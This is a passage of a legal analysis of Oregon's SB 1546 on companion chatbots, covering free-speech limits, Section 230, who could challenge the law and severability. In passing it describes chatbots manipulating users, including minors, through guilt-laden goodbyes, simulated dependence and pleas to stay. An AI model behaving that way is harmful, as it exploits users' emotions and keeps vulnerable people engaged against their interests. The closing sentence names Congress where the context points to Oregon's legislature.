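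Oregon's reminder is milder than a health warning because it makes no medical claim and the operator chooses the words. But it advises users to take a break, and a court might not treat advice as factual information. Even if a court struck down the advice, it would probably uphold the other half of the reminder, which repeats that the output is artificial.

#### Limits on what a companion says to minors

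The limits on simulated romance, dependence and guilt apply to what the companion says, and rules based on the content of speech usually face strict scrutiny. Minors have free-speech rights too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California had studies linking the games with aggression, but the Court held that they didn't prove the games caused it.

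Oregon could face the same problem. De Freitas and colleagues tested only adults in their experiment on manipulative goodbyes. They showed that such messages keep people talking, but not that the messages harm children.

*Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) also helps operators. The Supreme Court held that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors regulated speech as applied to a counselor who only talked with clients. Oregon would therefore struggle to argue that protecting a child from a harmful relationship means its limits regulate only conduct.

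A better reply for the state is that perhaps nobody chose the words of a companion chatbot's plea for a teenager to stay, whereas a counselor chooses what to tell a client and a game has human writers. The state could also argue that the plea is commercial speech, which usually gets intermediate scrutiny, because it encourages a customer to keep using a product. The limit on misrepresentation is even easier to defend, since the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud or misleading advertising.

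Sexual content is a partial exception to the usual rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny when it upheld a Texas law requiring adult websites to check ages. But in *Powell's Books v. Kroger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit struck down two Oregon laws on giving minors sexually explicit material because they covered too much that minors had a right to read. SB 1546 is narrower, because its duty on explicit content covers only explicit images and suggestions that the minor should have sex.

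A free-speech challenge could also lead courts to adopt the narrow reading of the romance provision, because judges often prefer a reading that avoids a constitutional problem. If the provision covers only statements that make a chatbot seem human, it works as a rule against deception, which is much easier to defend.

Oregon's constitution may be a greater obstacle. Under *State v. Robertson* (1982), a law written in terms of the content of speech is invalid unless it falls within a long-established exception, such as fraud or perjury. A law aimed at a harmful effect is more likely to survive. The limit on misrepresentation resembles the fraud exception, but no long-established exception obviously covers a chatbot's simulated loneliness. Oregon judges normally consider the state constitution before the federal one, so a case in state court might never reach the First Amendment.

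#### Rules about design

Some limits on design don't restrict speech. The closest appellate ruling concerns California's law against addictive social media feeds. NetChoice argued that the algorithms behind those feeds involve protected editorial judgment, according to EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief on California's side. The Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice hadn't shown that the feeds were expressive speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. Large technology companies have since sued over the law themselves.

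That ruling helps Oregon's limit on rewards most, because a daily streak or a bonus for chatting past midnight influences behavior while expressing little. But the limit also covers "affirmations", which include praise expressed in words. No one could tell whether a companion had broken the guilt rule without reading its message, although the rule resembles a design rule because it applies when a user tries to leave.

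SB 1546 doesn't require operators to verify ages, so it avoids one common legal challenge. Some courts have held that age checks prevent people from reaching speech they have a right to see. An operator could still argue that the "reason to believe" standard forces it to check every user's age. According to the Congressional Research Service, commentators have made the same argument about the "should have known" standard in the House bill. The argument is weaker against Oregon's law because an operator with no evidence of a user's age has no duties under the rules for minors.

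### Section 230

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It overrides inconsistent state claims, but it doesn't protect a service that is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information.

A companion chatbot's reply seems to fall outside that protection. If it tells a teenager "I need you", no other user wrote that sentence. An operator could argue that the model learned from other people's writing and was responding to the user's prompt, much as a search engine excerpts someone else's page. The comparison is weak because the model composes new text instead of repeating existing text.

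Two of Section 230's original sponsors, Oregon Senator Ron Wyden and former Representative Chris Cox, have said that it doesn't cover what generative AI produces. During arguments in a 2023 case about YouTube, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside it. Neither view is a court ruling, and *Garcia* didn't settle the question because the judge didn't decide the motion to dismiss on Section 230 grounds.

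User-made characters complicate the question. Suppose a user publishes a character called Jealous Girlfriend and instructs it never to let anyone say goodbye. The user wrote the instructions, but the company's model wrote the character's pleas to stay. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect a housing website for discriminatory questions it wrote and required users to answer, but did protect it for comments that users wrote freely in an open text box.

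By that reasoning, the company would probably be at least partly responsible for the pleas. It would have a much better defense for an opening message that the character's creator wrote and the app displayed word for word, or for messages from human users on an app like Linky, where people and AI characters share the platform.

Section 230 has little bearing on some of Oregon's duties because they don't depend on who wrote a message. For example, an operator breaks the rule on AI notices by failing to post one, and it can fail to have a suicide protocol before any conversation begins.

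In Kristin Bride's case, *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the Ninth Circuit rejected product liability claims against the maker of an anonymous messaging app because they would have held it responsible for what other users had written. But it allowed claims that the company had broken its promise to unmask and ban bullies. A parent suing over a companion's own words wouldn't usually face the obstacle Bride did, which was that other teenagers had written the messages.

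### Who could challenge SB 1546?

To challenge a state law before it takes effect, trade groups usually sue the official who would enforce it. That would be difficult in Oregon because, as Miller Nash points out, SB 1546 does not provide for enforcement by the attorney general.

The nearest precedent is *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), about a Texas abortion law that private individuals enforced through lawsuits. The Supreme Court didn't let clinics sue state judges, court clerks or the attorney general to block the law in advance. The case could continue only against certain licensing officials, and SB 1546 gives such officials no role. The federal government might face a similar difficulty. It also sued Texas, but the Court dismissed that case without deciding whether the government could bring it.

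An operator may therefore have to wait for a user to sue and then raise its constitutional objections as a defense. As a result, SB 1546 will probably take effect on January 1 before a court rules on any of them.

Technology companies are already challenging other state laws in court. NetChoice sued New York and Vermont in November over laws on children's use of online services, according to *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's general AI law. None of these cases concerns a companion chatbot law, but the rulings on required warnings and design could affect Oregon's law.

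### What would survive if one part fell?

SB 1546 has no severability clause, which would say that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes down part of it. It doesn't need one, because under Oregon's general rule, ORS 174.040, courts presume that the legislature wanted the remaining parts to stay in force.

The rule has three exceptions. The remaining parts also lose effect if the statute itself provides for that, if they depend so heavily on the invalid part that the legislature clearly wouldn't have passed them without it, or if they are too incomplete to carry out what the legislature intended.

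Most of SB 1546's requirements can work independently of one another. If a court struck down the limits on romance and guilt, operators could still post AI notices, refer users to 988 and publish their reports. A court could probably also strike down a single limit, such as the one on simulated dependence, and keep the others.

Losing the right to sue would damage the law most, because no one would have specific authority to enforce the duties. A court might well keep the duties, since they would still make sense without that right. An operator could argue that the legislature wouldn't have passed them alone, since every version of the bill included the right to sue. But the free-speech objections mostly concern particular duties, so a court that accepted those objections would have little reason to strike down the right to sue for violations of the other duties. Congress could remove the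 right to sue and leave the duties in place.
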